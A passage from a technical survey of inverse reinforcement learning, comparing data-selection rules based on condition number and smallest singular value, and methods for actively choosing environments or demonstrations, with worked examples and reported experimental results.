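Larger differences between options are not always more informative. Suppose the weak component of the expert's weights is 3, and the observer can offer a choice between (q, −q) and (−q, q). At q = 1 the expert takes the better option almost every time, so a choice adds only 0.0016 to the curvature. It adds 0.017 at q = 0.1 and 0.049 at q = 0.3, where the expert still makes a mistake about 7% of the time. The most informative menu therefore depends on the weights the observer is trying to learn.

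### Selecting data by singular values

Control engineers have built data selection into IRL for systems they observe in real time. *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar, 2018) starts from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which holds at every moment along an optimal trajectory. The equation is linear in the unknown weights of the cost and value functions, so each recorded moment supplies linear equations, and the observer solves a stored set of them by least squares. One weight has to be known in advance to fix the scale.

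A system that has nearly settled keeps producing almost the same equations. Once its memory is full, the observer therefore replaces stored data with data from a new moment only if this sufficiently lowers the condition number of the matrix that least squares inverts. The paper's text describes maximizing the condition number, but its algorithm lowers it. The observer can also ask the demonstrator what it would do in a randomly chosen state, and keep the answer if it improves the estimate.

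Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances*, select data by the smallest singular value instead, but only to estimate the system's dynamics. Their theorem on the cost weights assumes that the smallest singular value of the stored data stays above some positive level. A higher level makes the error shrink faster and lowers the bound on the error that remains when the features cannot represent the cost or value function exactly.

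The smallest singular value is a better guide to statistical accuracy than the condition number. Data with eigenvalues 100 and 10 are more informative in every direction than data with eigenvalues 5 and 5, but have a higher condition number. Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar want a low condition number for numerical stability rather than statistical accuracy. Both measures can change when the features are transformed. Whitening reduces the condition number of the thousand choices at q = 0.1 from 100 to 1 without changing the information they contain.

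In *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested methods that use stored data on linear systems with quadratic costs and noisy measurements. The simulated agent added a known signal to its optimal control to keep its trajectory informative. At the highest noise level, the relative errors of five weights summed to about 1.4 and 1.5 for two versions of their method and 5.5 for an earlier one. All of these methods reuse stored data, so the comparison does not show how much the selection rule contributed. The convergence theorems also assume noise-free measurements.

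Selection of this kind makes sense when memory is limited or old records are unreliable. An observer who can keep all the data and models the noise correctly gains no information by discarding some of it. When the expert is noisy, it is also important to select demonstrations by the options available, not by the expert's choices, because discarding inconvenient choices biases the estimate.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

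A learner can gain more by choosing which demonstrations to collect. Villin and colleagues consider a learner that picks an environment from a fixed set in each round and watches the expert act there. This suits a robotics lab where changing an object's mass or friction is easy but a skilled operator's time is scarce. It doesn't help someone who has only a log of past taxi trips.

The learner picks the environment with the largest information gain, which is the ratio of new to collected curvature that also bounds the loss from transfer. After 1,000 choices at q = 0.1, another choice from the same menu has a gain of 0.001 and one from the q = 1 menu has a gain of 0.1, so the learner switches. Because a change of features affects both curvatures in the same way, the learner picks the same environment before and after whitening.

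The curvatures depend on the unknown weights, so the learner first cycles through all the environments in the warm-up phase to get a usable estimate. After the warm-up, and if each round has a limited number of demonstrations, the worst shortfall across the set is at most of order

d* · d_U / (number of demonstrations),

up to logarithmic factors, where d_U is the number of learnable directions. For a learner who keeps cycling, their analysis gives the number of environments in place of d_U. Suppose, for example, that only one of 100 four-option menus has q = 1 and the rest have q = 0.1. Cycling through them for 1,000 choices collects a total curvature of about 20 along the weak direction for a nearly uniform expert. A learner who always chose the q = 1 menu would collect 1,000.

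The experiments show the same dependence on how much the environments differ. In random problems with ten equivalent environments, selection made no difference, as expected. When some environments were similar and others very unusual, the learner concentrated on those that transferred well to the rest and on the most isolated environment. After 100 demonstrations, the worst shortfall in 1,000 new environments was 0.126 without a warm-up and 0.136 with one, compared with 0.196 for cycling. A rule by Buening and colleagues, which selects environments where the current reward estimate would do worst, reached 0.165. The theorem does not predict this advantage over cycling, because these problems almost certainly have more than ten learnable directions.

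The gain was larger in a set of 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, active selection reached the same worst shortfall with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. There, the soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward. All these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the method needs an optimal policy for each one, which takes a lot of computation for large sets.

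Other work keeps the environment fixed and chooses the demonstrations within it. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects full trajectories by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. In simulated gridworlds, this left less uncertainty and produced better policies, though the paper describes the study as preliminary. Villin and colleagues report that Bajgar and colleagues have also proved PAC guarantees for a Bayesian learner that chooses single states to ask about.

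For reward tables, Lindner and colleagues' experiments show that a poor selection rule can be worse than random exploration. In their environment with four paths, a simple version of AceIRL that heads for the most uncertain states needed about 24,000 samples to find a reasonably good policy, while random exploration needed 18,000. The full version, which estimates how much each exploration plan would reduce uncertainty and concentrates on policies that could still be optimal, needed about 11,000.
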